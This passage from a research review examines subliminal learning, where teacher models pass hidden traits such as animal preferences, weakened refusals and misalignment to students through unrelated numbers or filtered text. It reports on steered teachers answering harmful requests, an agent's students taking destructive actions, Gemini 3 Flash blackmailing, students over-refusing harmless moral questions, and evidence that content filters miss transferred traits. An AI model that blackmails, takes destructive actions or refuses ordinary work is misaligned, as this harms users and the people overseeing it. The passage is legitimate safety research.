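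*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) offers a way to combine these findings. If a trait depends on a single word, its signal can travel through the output vocabulary, which models may share even when their initial weights differ. When the researchers forced the signal through a random output layer instead, shared initialisation mattered again. Transfer was 0.048 with shared initialisation and 0.016 without it, both far below transfer through the ordinary vocabulary.

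More complex traits may not be able to pass between models this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from the Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters. The Nemotron model scored 9.5 percent on letter counting, compared with 9.3 percent for a control trained on text from the original Qwen model. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9 percent when trained on it directly.

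## Does this transfer require shared ancestry?

In 2025, the evidence suggested that subliminal learning needs a teacher and a student built from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, and their theorem assumed shared starting weights. In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, still described the effect as needing a shared base model.

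This belief implied that most siblings in a model family would be safe from each other's hidden traits, because models of different sizes cannot start from the same weights unless the developer prunes one from the other.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives a reason to believe that transfer requires shared ancestry. It treats the teacher as something close to a random network that turns a preference into numbers. On this account, a student can recover the preference from the numbers only if its internal structures match the teacher's. But if training on similar data produces matching structures by itself, the argument does not require a shared starting point.

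In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested whether this transfer requires shared ancestry by varying one shared property at a time. They found some transfer in every condition, but it was usually much weaker between different models than between copies of one model.

### Taking a shared ancestry apart

Copies of one model have everything in common, so comparing them with unrelated models cannot show which shared property matters. Tang and colleagues therefore used small base models with documented histories. Some versions of Pythia-160M in the PolyPythias collection have the same initial weights but were trained on their text in a different order. Others differ in both initial weights and text order. They also used OLMo models with about a billion parameters, trained on three different collections of text.

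The collection also includes three models labelled as having different initial weights but the same data order. However, when the team compared saved copies from the first steps of training, they found that all three had the original model's initial weights. Anyone who relied on the labels would have tested a shared initialisation by mistake. The team trained two new models with different initial weights and retrained the original as a check.

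The first experiments used hard labels. The team fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", all completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. A filter kept only well-formed lists, and the team trained a student on 10,000 of them. They then measured the probability that the student would complete 50 new openings with the teacher's animal. Before training, this probability was about 0.1 to 1.2 percent in the 160-million-parameter models.

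Every student had a matched control, a copy of the same student model trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference. The gain is the student's probability minus the control's. If a student names dogs with a probability of 7 percent and its control with 1 percent, the gain is 6 percentage points.

Most combinations of settings produced little transfer between different models, and an average could have hidden a real effect in a minority of runs, so the team counted the students that beat every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. With 30 training settings, a pair has 30 controls. If the teacher's preference had no effect and all settings behaved alike, a student would beat all 30 about 3 percent of the time (1 in 31).

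The team then checked the counts by randomly reassigning the labels "student" and "control" among runs with the same settings. For Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. The count was 586 or lower in 95 percent of the 20,000 reassignments and never reached 5,010.

### How much transfer remained

| What differs between teacher and student | Animals tested | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those, in points | Largest gain, in points |
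|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | | |
| Nothing (same model) | Dog, cat, lion, pig | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Data order | Dog, cat, lion, pig | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Initial weights | Dog, cat, lion, pig | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Initial weights and data order | Dog, cat, lion, pig | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | | |
| Nothing (same model) | Elephant | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Text collection | Elephant | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
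| Initial weights | Elephant | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Initial weights and text collection | Elephant | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | | |
| Size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | Dog | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | Dog | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The median gain includes only students that beat every control. Of 100 students whose initial weights and data order both differed from their teacher's, 19 beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Of 100 students that were copies of their teacher's base model, 97 beat every control, with a median gain of 35.3 points. The median also does not reflect a few very large gains, including one of 61.1 points between models with different initial weights and data orders.

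The rows are also hard to compare because they cover different animals. The test across sizes used only dogs, which gave much larger gains than pigs or lions. This is why the table shows a larger gain for a difference in size (1.9 points) than for a difference in initial weights and data order (0.8 points). For dogs alone, the median gain between models of the same size that differed in both initial weights and data order was 5.6 points, and 14 percent of students beat every control. A difference in size therefore went with smaller gains, though slightly more students beat every control.

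A student might also beat its controls for a reason unrelated to the teacher's preference. The fine-tuned teachers often stopped after one or two numbers, while the base model usually continued to the length limit, so students and controls trained on lists of different lengths. To check for general side effects, the team measured the probabilities of nine other animals. When the dog preference passed into Pythia-160M from other models, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 points, and no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points. Dogs were already one of the most likely answers, so this check alone cannot rule out a general shift towards common answers. But preferences for cats, lions and pigs also passed between models with different initial weights and data orders, which a shift towards dogs would not explain.

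### Initial weights, data and finished weights

In Pythia, a shared initialisation made transfer stronger. For the dog preference, the average gain was about 7 points higher between models with the same initial weights but different data orders than between models that differed in both. Sharing only the data order brought no such advantage. The evidence was also weakest in that condition, where the lion preference narrowly missed statistical significance.

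OLMo gave a different result. Transfer was again strongest between copies of one model, but sharing the initial weights made no detectable difference among pairs of different models. Sharing the text collection didn't either, although the team had only three pairs of models to test this. An OLMo model's initial weights may matter less by the end of training, or the experiment may have been too small to detect their effect.

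The advantage of being the same model disappeared when the team retrained Pythia-160M under almost identical conditions. They used the original initial weights, the same text in the same order, and the same version of the training software. The main difference was the use of 8 graphics processors instead of 32, which changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. These tiny differences accumulated over 143,000 training steps, and transfer between the original and the repeat was only about as strong as between two models with the same initial weights and different data orders.

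The strongest transfer required the teacher and student to come from the same finished weights, and a nearly identical training history was not a good substitute. "Ancestry" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what matters most. Two sibling models that a developer trains separately on the same data differ more than the original and its repeat.

The length of the student's training also affects the comparison. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students for up to 20 passes over the same 10,000 lists. Average transfer between copies peaked after 3 to 10 passes and then fell, while average transfer between different models was still rising at the end. The long training made the Pythia students worse at predicting ordinary text, so the largest gains may not occur in commercial distillation. But transfer was detectable after much shorter training, and the OLMo students became hardly any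 worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Transfer through probabilities

To test on-policy distillation, the team gave the teachers a preference for an animal in a more natural way, by fine-tuning them on about 8,000 documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. For example, an article about an autumn festival mentioned bears on the posters.

The student then continued short extracts from Pythia's pretraining text. The filter excluded any continuation that named an animal or used a word associated with one. At every remaining position, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities across the full vocabulary. The controls learned from a teacher fine-tuned on similar documents without animals.

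This time, every student of the same size as its teacher gained more of the preference than its control, whether or not the two models shared initial weights or data order. Pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. The team then paired models of different sizes and families, including Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and two generations of Qwen. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the average gain was at least 2 points and clearly above zero. In 13 of the 30, the student gained more than it did from a teacher built from its own base model.

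The teacher's probabilities probably explain much of this. The text never mentions bears, but the vocabulary contains the word "bear", and the teacher gives it a probability at every position. Fine-tuning had made animal-related words far more common among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens. A student that matches those probabilities learns about bears directly.

Tang and colleagues tested this by removing 43 animal names from the loss in a version of the experiment that used only the ten most likely tokens at each position. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but did not disappear, while almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The results for different sizes therefore seem to depend mostly on the animals' names in the shared vocabulary, and are weak evidence that a trait can pass between models of different sizes through unrelated tokens alone.

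They still matter to a developer, because filtering the text does not change the teacher's probabilities. The transfer does not require on-policy training either. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities on real text from the pretraining collection, about as much transferred. With the number of training steps fixed, a few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90 percent as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

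Storing only the teacher's most likely tokens to save space can increase unwanted transfer. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M was strongest when the team kept 5 to 30 tokens per position, and weaker with the full vocabulary. With so few tokens, the loss puts more weight on the teacher's top-ranked tokens, and fine-tuning had moved "bears" up the ranking.

Testing a teacher's behaviour would not reliably predict how much its students inherit. In one comparison, two sets of documents gave teachers about equally strong preferences for bears. One set mentioned bears near the start of each document and the other near the end. Students inherited far less of the preference from teachers trained on the first set. The team concludes that a developer needs to examine a teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. This comparison used only one animal and copies of Pythia-160M, so the size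 of the effect may differ for other animals or models.

### Some models are better teachers than students

How much of a trait passes between two models can depend on which one is the teacher. In the on-policy experiments, Pythia-160M passed the bear preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to a copy of itself, but it acquired little from any of them. Transfer failed in four of the 30 pairs, and in all four Pythia-160M was learning from a teacher with at least a billion parameters.

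The rest of the evidence doesn't support a rule that small siblings are protected when larger models teach them, the usual direction of distillation in model families. Pythia-410M acquired the preference from larger teachers, though it passed more to the models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than it acquired from them. Among the Pythia models of 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, direction made no clear difference. The ratio of sizes doesn't explain the pattern either. Pythia-410M is about 2.5 times as large as Pythia-160M, and the 1-billion model is about 2.5 times as large as Pythia-410M, but only the first pair showed a clear asymmetry.

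With hard labels, the average gain in points from transfer between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M did not differ significantly by direction. Relative to the student's original probability of naming a dog, transfer was slightly stronger from the larger model to the smaller, the opposite of the on-policy result.

Transfer was also asymmetric between models of the same size and architecture. Several Pythia models passed the dog preference to Pythia-160M more strongly than to each other. Among the OLMo models, the one trained on the C4 web dataset was a comparatively strong teacher for both of the others, while the one trained on the Dolma dataset was a comparatively strong student. The pattern varied between animals, so a model's strength as a teacher or student is not fixed.

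To see how the two abilities develop, Tang and colleagues used copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. For 13 combinations of model and animal, they paired each of 13 saved copies as a teacher with each of the 13 as a student, using number lists. A simple formula describes the results well:

$$M_{ts}\approx a_t\,b_s$$

Here $M_{ts}$ is the gain when the copy saved at step $t$ teaches the copy saved at step $s$. The factor $a_t$ measures how well the teacher passes on a preference, and $b_s$ measures how readily the student acquires one.

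Suppose an early copy has $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, and a late one has $a=0.8$ and $b=0.5$. The early copy gives a student like itself a gain of only 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.06, but it gives the late copy a gain of 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30. The late copy gives the early one a gain of only 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08. A developer who tested the early copy only on itself would badly underestimate what it could pass on.

The product explained 85 to 97 percent of the variation in the Pythia results. Adding a term for copies saved close together raised this to 95 to 98 percent, and the improved formula also predicted results the team had left out when fitting it. It fitted three of four OLMo models about as well and the fourth much less well. A rival formula, in which the gain depends only on the less trained of the two copies, predicts the same result in both directions, so it cannot explain any asymmetry.

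In the on-policy experiments, models could pass on a preference earlier in training than they could acquire one. A teacher fine-tuned from a copy saved after 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps could pass the bear preference to students saved much later, but fully trained teachers passed almost nothing to a student saved at step 2,000. This pattern held in all 33 sets of comparisons, including those between models with different initial weights or training text. The ability to acquire the preference appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

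If teaching and learning are separate abilities, that could explain why transfer between two different models depends on which one is the teacher, but most of the evidence for the formula comes from copies of a single model. Researchers do not yet know what makes a model a good teacher or a receptive student.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models with only 160 million parameters and no post-training. Feng and colleagues tried something similar with larger models trained to follow instructions. They prompted Qwen2.5 7B to love cats, collected one million lists of numbers from it, and trained both Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Qwen on them.

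Before training, Llama named the cat as its favourite animal in none of 1,000 answers. Afterwards, it did so in a few percent, compared with 57 to 80 percent for the Qwen student, depending on the LoRA settings. The researchers ran each setting only once, but a smaller experiment with 200,000 lists and two runs per student showed the same gap. As in Tang and colleagues' hard-label findings, transfer between families was real but weak. Cloud and colleagues may have found none because an effect this small is easy to miss with 10,000 lists. Feng and colleagues add that Schrodi and colleagues had already reported some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models.

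The gap fits Blank and colleagues' steering-vector account. Across ten traits, adding a vector taken from one model improved predictions most reliably for number lists written by that same model.

Dubiński and colleagues failed to transfer letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, but they used far less data than Feng and colleagues' million lists, so their result does not rule out transferring such a skill.

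Transfer through ordinary text differs from transfer through numbers. Research on data poisoning has found that preferences can cross between model families through filtered answers, but Feng and colleagues report that such answers often keep subtle traces of the preference. Similar traces could explain Conmy's results with students from other families. A trait can transfer without shared ancestry if the text contains hints that any model can understand.

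### Siblings and pruned models

The experiment closest to an ordinary model family used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which trained on the same text in the same order. The team compared this pair with pairs of the same sizes that trained on data in different orders. The table gives the share of students that beat every control, followed by their median gain in the probability of naming a dog.

| Teacher and student | Same data order | Different data order |
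|---|---|---|
| 160M teaches 410M | 18%, 0.9 points | 20%, 1.4 points |
| 410M teaches 160M | 31%, 3.6 points | 11%, 4.0 points |

Sharing a data order seems to have helped when the larger model taught the smaller one, the usual direction in a family. Averaged over all students, the gain was 1.2 points higher, but this result only just reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. When the smaller model was the teacher, sharing a data order made no significant difference.

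Models in a commercial family often have more in common than these two Pythia models. The smaller Gemma 2 models learned from a larger model's probabilities throughout pretraining. This might make the internal structures of teacher and student more similar and make later transfer through unrelated text easier. These experiments cannot show whether this happens, because the Pythia models had no common teacher.

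A pruned sibling such as the 14-billion-parameter Ministral shares weights with its parent and trains to match the parent's probabilities, so it would probably acquire hidden traits from its parent more readily than an unrelated model of the same size. But retraining on a trillion tokens or more changes those weights a great deal, and much smaller differences were enough to remove most of the special compatibility between Pythia-160M and its repeat.

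No published study appears to have tested subliminal learning between a parent model and its pruned child. The closest evidence concerns traits a model had before pruning. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that some planted behaviours partly survive pruning. This shows what a child can inherit through its weights, but not whether it picks up traits more readily from its parent's text or probabilities than from those of an unrelated model.

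Researchers could test this directly by giving a copy of the parent a harmless preference and having it write number lists. They would then train two students of the same size and shape on those lists, one pruned from the parent and the other trained from random weights. Each student would need a control trained on lists from the unchanged parent. Repeating the test at several points during the pruned model's retraining would show whether any extra transfer fades as the weights move away from the parent's.

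## How much of a teacher's alignment or misalignment survives distillation?

In experiments where researchers changed a teacher's behaviour, students have acquired between almost none and nearly 90 percent of the change. The share depends on the behaviour, the training data and whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its output probabilities. A student may also pick up its teacher's skills but stop refusing harmful requests, because ordinary training data contains few requests that a model should refuse.

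### The transfer ratio

A transfer ratio expresses the surviving share as one number. Researchers change a teacher's behaviour, train one student on the changed teacher's answers and a control student on the original teacher's answers, and then compare the two differences:

$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{changed}}-S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{changed}}-T_{\text{original}}}$$

$S$ and $T$ are the rates of the behaviour in the students and the teachers. Suppose the change raises a teacher's rate of harmful answers from 4 to 92 percent, a difference of 88 points. If the control student gives harmful answers 6 percent of the time and the other student 60 percent, the difference between them is 54 points, and the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61.

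Those figures come from König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They used Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, each as both teacher and student. To weaken a teacher's refusals without retraining it, they computed a steering vector for refusal and subtracted it as the teacher answered. Subtracting a larger multiple of the vector made the teacher more harmful. Each teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and the team trained students on the answers. They then gave every model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a publicly available safety test. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model answered harmfully.

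| Steering strength | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 1 | 14 | 45 | 94 | 97 |
| Llama student | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama transfer ratio | | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen teacher | 4 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen student | 6 | 12 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| Qwen transfer ratio | | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher answered nearly every harmful request, while the Qwen students got steadily less safe. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's own safety training counteracts the teacher's influence up to a point, but they did not test this.

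The individual ratios are imprecise because the test has only 100 prompts. For the Qwen student at 60 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 69 percent. At the strongest setting, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so 0.25 is a more reliable estimate for Llama than 0.32. The team did not steer a teacher with a random vector for comparison, so the students could be refusing less partly because steering damaged the teacher's writing in general.

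### Training methods and data

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training the student. They misaligned the teachers by fine-tuning them on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. Each student started from the same original model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the training text, a filter removed any misaligned answers.

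The score is the percentage of answers that are coherent but misaligned. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original model scored 6.7 and the teachers averaged 83.3. The ratios below use the original model as the baseline for both teacher and student, without a control student.

| Training method | Score, varied prompts | Ratio | Score, maths problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 0.66 | 25.6 | 0.25 |
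| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 0.79 | 24.5 | 0.23 |
| Soft labels on the teacher's text | 71.5 | 0.85 | 31.8 | 0.33 |

Maths problems transferred far less misalignment, even though the students trained on more than six times as many of them. This is probably because maths solutions rarely show how a teacher treats people.

On-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than SFT on the varied prompts, even though the teacher wrote none of the training text. In a further test, the team also filtered the student's own text, removing 15 to 20 percent of it, but the student became just as misaligned. Inspecting the text would therefore not have protected the student.

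Another experiment separated the teacher's influence from that of the text. The team made one Qwen3 14B teacher misaligned through medical tutoring and another through summaries of sports texts. Each teacher then supplied soft labels for its own text and for the other's. Students of the medical teacher averaged 52.8 percent on its own text and 51.7 percent on the other teacher's. Students of the sports teacher averaged 16.4 and 12.8 percent. With soft labels, the model that supplies the probabilities matters much more than the model that wrote the text.

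These students were copies of their teacher's original model, whereas most siblings differ in size. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used smaller students with different base models. They trained two versions of Qwen3 32B as teachers, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model must choose between its task and human safety, the first avoided harm in 24.9 percent of cases and the second in 56.3 percent, a gap of 31.4 points. Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers.

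Students trained on those answers differed in the same direction as their teachers. The gap was 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 23.5 for IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, or 88 and 75 percent of the gap between the teachers. About 2 percent of the tokens were divergence tokens, where the two teachers would have written different tokens. Leaving these out of the training loss reduced the gaps to 19.6 and 9.5 points.

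On-policy distillation transferred much less in this study, with gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points. Askin and colleagues found the opposite on their varied prompts. The base models may explain the difference, since a teacher can score a copy of itself exactly but can only approximate scores for a student with a different vocabulary. The two studies also used different questions and traits.

The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and its Granite students hardly differed. Even with the Qwen teachers, the students' refusals of openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. A developer who tested only refusals could therefore miss a change in how a student weighs human safety against its task. Preference training after distillation made the students more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of the unmodified teacher.

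Nobody can calculate a transfer ratio for some traits, such as a model's stated identity, because there is no version of Claude or GPT-4o without that identity to serve as the original teacher. The identity experiments described earlier still show why a control student matters. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model called itself GPT in 25.6 percent of its replies before any training and in 70.5 percent after training on GPT-4o's answers. But training on answers written by people had already raised the figure to 45.5 percent, so GPT-4o's answers account for only 25 of the 45 points. The students also tended to name older, better-known models than their teacher, as we would expect if they recognised a familiar style.

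### Students copy skills more readily than refusals

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a skill with a refusal habit. The researchers fine-tuned some teachers on exam questions and others to refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers then answered everyday instructions from the Dolly collection, and students trained on those answers.

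The exam skill transferred through text. A Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 57.3 percent on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, after learning from an exam-trained teacher. It scored 49.2 percent with an ordinary teacher and 50.0 percent before training. The refusal habit transferred only through soft labels. When the trigger was present, the teachers refused 99 to 100 percent of the time, and the table shows how often each student refused.

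| Teacher and student | SFT on the teacher's text | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 1.7B | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 0.6B | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma, 4B to 4B | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma, 4B to 2B | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Training a teacher on exam questions changes its answers on many subjects, but adding a triggered refusal leaves its other answers almost unchanged. The trigger in this table consisted of common words, such as "name" and "many". When one of these words appears alone, the teacher may still answer but be slightly more likely to refuse, and soft labels would record that change.

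This is one of the few experiments in which one teacher taught students of two sizes. The smaller student acquired less of the habit in both families. However, the students that were the same size as the teacher also shared its original weights, so size may not be the only reason.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) examines the ordinary refusals that developers train into models, rather than a planted trigger. The researchers used three pairs of sibling models, and the teacher and student in each pair had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They then trained each student on Dolly, a harmless dataset, with either SFT alone or SFT plus the teacher's soft labels. The table shows the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that each student answered.

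| Student and teacher | Before | After SFT | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

After distillation, the students scored 6.5 to 9.2 points higher on following ordinary instructions, but they also answered more harmful requests. The teacher caused only part of this decline in safety, since Qwen's safety fell as much with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On SORRY-Bench, a second safety test, the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered rose from 16.0 percent to 53.2 percent with SFT and 51.4 percent with distillation. Much of the decline therefore comes from training on data that contains no examples of refusals.

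The format of the training text also matters. The figures above are for text with special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Without the markers, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench after distillation was only 19.2 percent, but the student also improved less at following instructions. The Gemma results do not fully support Budathoki and colleagues' view that the damage comes mainly from the student's format, because the rate stayed below 19 percent whenever only the teacher or only the student used the markers.

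*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) studied a more extreme case, in which students trained only on a medical model's harmless answers, with no refusals among them. The loss of safety can also be small. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six released students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with the models they were built on. The students' refusal rates were 1.3 points lower on one measure and 4.9 points lower on another.

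Adding safe answers to the training data may not make a student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of the test prompts. Training on its answers raised Gemma 2 2B's unsafe rate from 5.0 to 21.6 percent, further from the teacher's. Qwen3 8B also became slightly less safe, while the change in Llama 3 8B was within the variation between runs.

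About a third of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of sensitive subjects rather than plain refusals. When the researchers removed these answers, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed. A small student may learn from such answers to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher stops.

Distillation can also make a model refuse too much. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that students of reasoning models refused 32.0 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary models trained to follow instructions. The students' toxicity on harmless prompts rose only from 17.7 to 20.3 percent, but their rate of stereotyped answers doubled, so a single overall safety score would obscure how much these changes differed.

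### Passing on safe behaviour deliberately

Alignment survives distillation much better when developers choose the teacher and prompts for that purpose. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train students that harmful fine-tuning had misaligned. All three training methods brought the students close to the original model's behaviour, whereas misaligned teachers never made students fully as misaligned as they were. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training makes a return to alignment easier. The comparison is uneven for the methods that use the teacher's text, because the team filtered the misaligned teachers' answers but not the aligned teachers'.

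A small model can teach safety to a larger one. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages in its pretraining data as safe articles and refusals. An ordinary student of the same size learned by continuing prompts from that data, guided by SafeLM's probabilities. Fine-tuning the student on mathematics, which often weakens refusals, then raised the success rate of attacks by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a similar model that had received only the usual safety post-training.

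The student also kept more of its general ability, averaging 48.2 percent on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.4 percent for its teacher. The method worked with larger Llama students of 3 and 8 billion parameters too. A developer could therefore train one small sibling for safety and use it to teach the rest. However, the students in this study needed prompts about safety, which ordinary distillation data mostly lacks.

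Students don't have to copy a safe teacher's excessive refusals. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its on-policy student became safer without acquiring that habit. Unsafe habits can also appear only in some situations. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of a destructive agent became more likely to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, but they still largely obeyed explicit prohibitions, so a test made up of clear prohibitions would have missed the change.

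### Abilities that a teacher has but does not show

Developers sometimes suppress a dangerous ability in a finished model, a process called unlearning. The ability usually remains in the weights, and a little fine-tuning restores it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a student distilled from the suppressed model mostly lacks the ability.

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They trained a student from random weights to match the suppressed model's probabilities, then tried to bring back Korean in both models with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning. The suppressed model relearned it quickly, but the student took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model that had never trained on Korean. The researchers saw the same pattern when they suppressed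 multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

The student's random initialisation was essential. In another test, Lee and colleagues took a model with both abilities and trained it to match a model that had never had the unwanted one. Its outputs became almost identical to the other model's, but it still relearned the unwanted ability much faster than the other model learned it.

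This result is compatible with subliminal learning, because a well-suppressed ability, unlike a preference for owls, has little effect on the teacher's output probabilities. But a pruned sibling starts with its parent's weights, so it may keep a suppressed ability that a sibling trained from random weights would not acquire. Lee and colleagues did not test pruned models.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them through distillation. If $N$ is random noise, the damaged weights are

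$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 · 0.50 + 0.6 · 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.212. A larger $\alpha$ removes more of the hidden ability but makes the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It needed labels for 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

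The method worked less well on a realistic problem, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B. Relearning became harder, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general performance. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. A developer who already plans to distil a smaller sibling would avoid most of the extra computation by suppressing the ability in the teacher first.

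### From one step to a chain

Suppose each distillation step keeps 60 percent of a trait, a figure invented for illustration. A chain of three steps would leave 0.6 · 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 percent, in the smallest model. Distilling the smallest model directly from the teacher takes one step and would leave 60 percent.

No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction by training one family both ways and comparing the models' behaviour. The prediction also assumes that distilling into a much smaller model preserves as much of a trait as distilling into a slightly smaller one. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, student models smaller than the teacher acquired less than those of the same size, so direct distillation into the smallest sibling might preserve only 30 percent of the trait.

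The ratio can also change as the trait weakens. In König and colleagues' experiment, Qwen teachers that answered 92, 59 and 23 percent of harmful requests produced students that answered 60, 25 and 12 percent, respectively. If trained students passed on the trait as steered models do, a three-step chain would go roughly from 92 to 60 to 25 to 12 percent. Only about 7 percent of the original increase would remain, compared with 23 percent at a constant ratio of 0.61. A Llama chain would lose nearly all of the fault at the second step.

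*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, the ten-generation experiment mentioned earlier, found the opposite pattern. Every model was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B that trained on number lists from the model before it. The first teacher mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6 percent after one step, but it was still 21.1 percent after ten. On average, each later step kept about 90 percent of the previous rate.

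The first step differed from the rest because the original teacher had trained on text about owls and every later model on numbers. The researchers also chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed their filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote so much ordinary text that few number lists remained after filtering, and the trait disappeared immediately. When tested without Qwen's default instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, even though the trait was still detectable inside them.

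Ratios can also exceed one, as when Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed more often than its teacher. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such growth over many generations, using seven traits including flattery and contempt for humanity. When each generation started from the original model and trained on its predecessor's text, the traits mostly faded or held steady. In one set of 270 runs on generated documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 runs, and growth usually came with less coherent writing.

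Preference training, however, often amplified traits from one generation to the next, sometimes to an extreme, when each model started from its predecessor's weights. The team trained each model to prefer the previous generation's answers to the original model's. Starting each generation from the original weights instead mostly prevented this amplification.

All the models in these chains were the same size, so the results may not apply to a family in which each model is smaller than the last. They do suggest that a trait is more likely to grow along a chain that passes on post-trained weights, as NVIDIA's did, than along one that prunes base models, as Mistral's did. The risk would be greatest if the developer repeated preference training at every size, using the previous model's answers as the preferred ones.

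## Do related models make the same mistakes?

Models from one family share only somewhat more mistakes than unrelated models do, because strong models from different developers also share many. A student model repeats some of its teacher's mistakes, and a model that grades other models tends to favour those trained on text it generated.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is weak evidence that they are related. A better measure is how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong answers would match one time in three.

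Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 such questions correctly. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. They choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20, so their agreement when both are wrong is 0.60, compared with 0.33 by chance.

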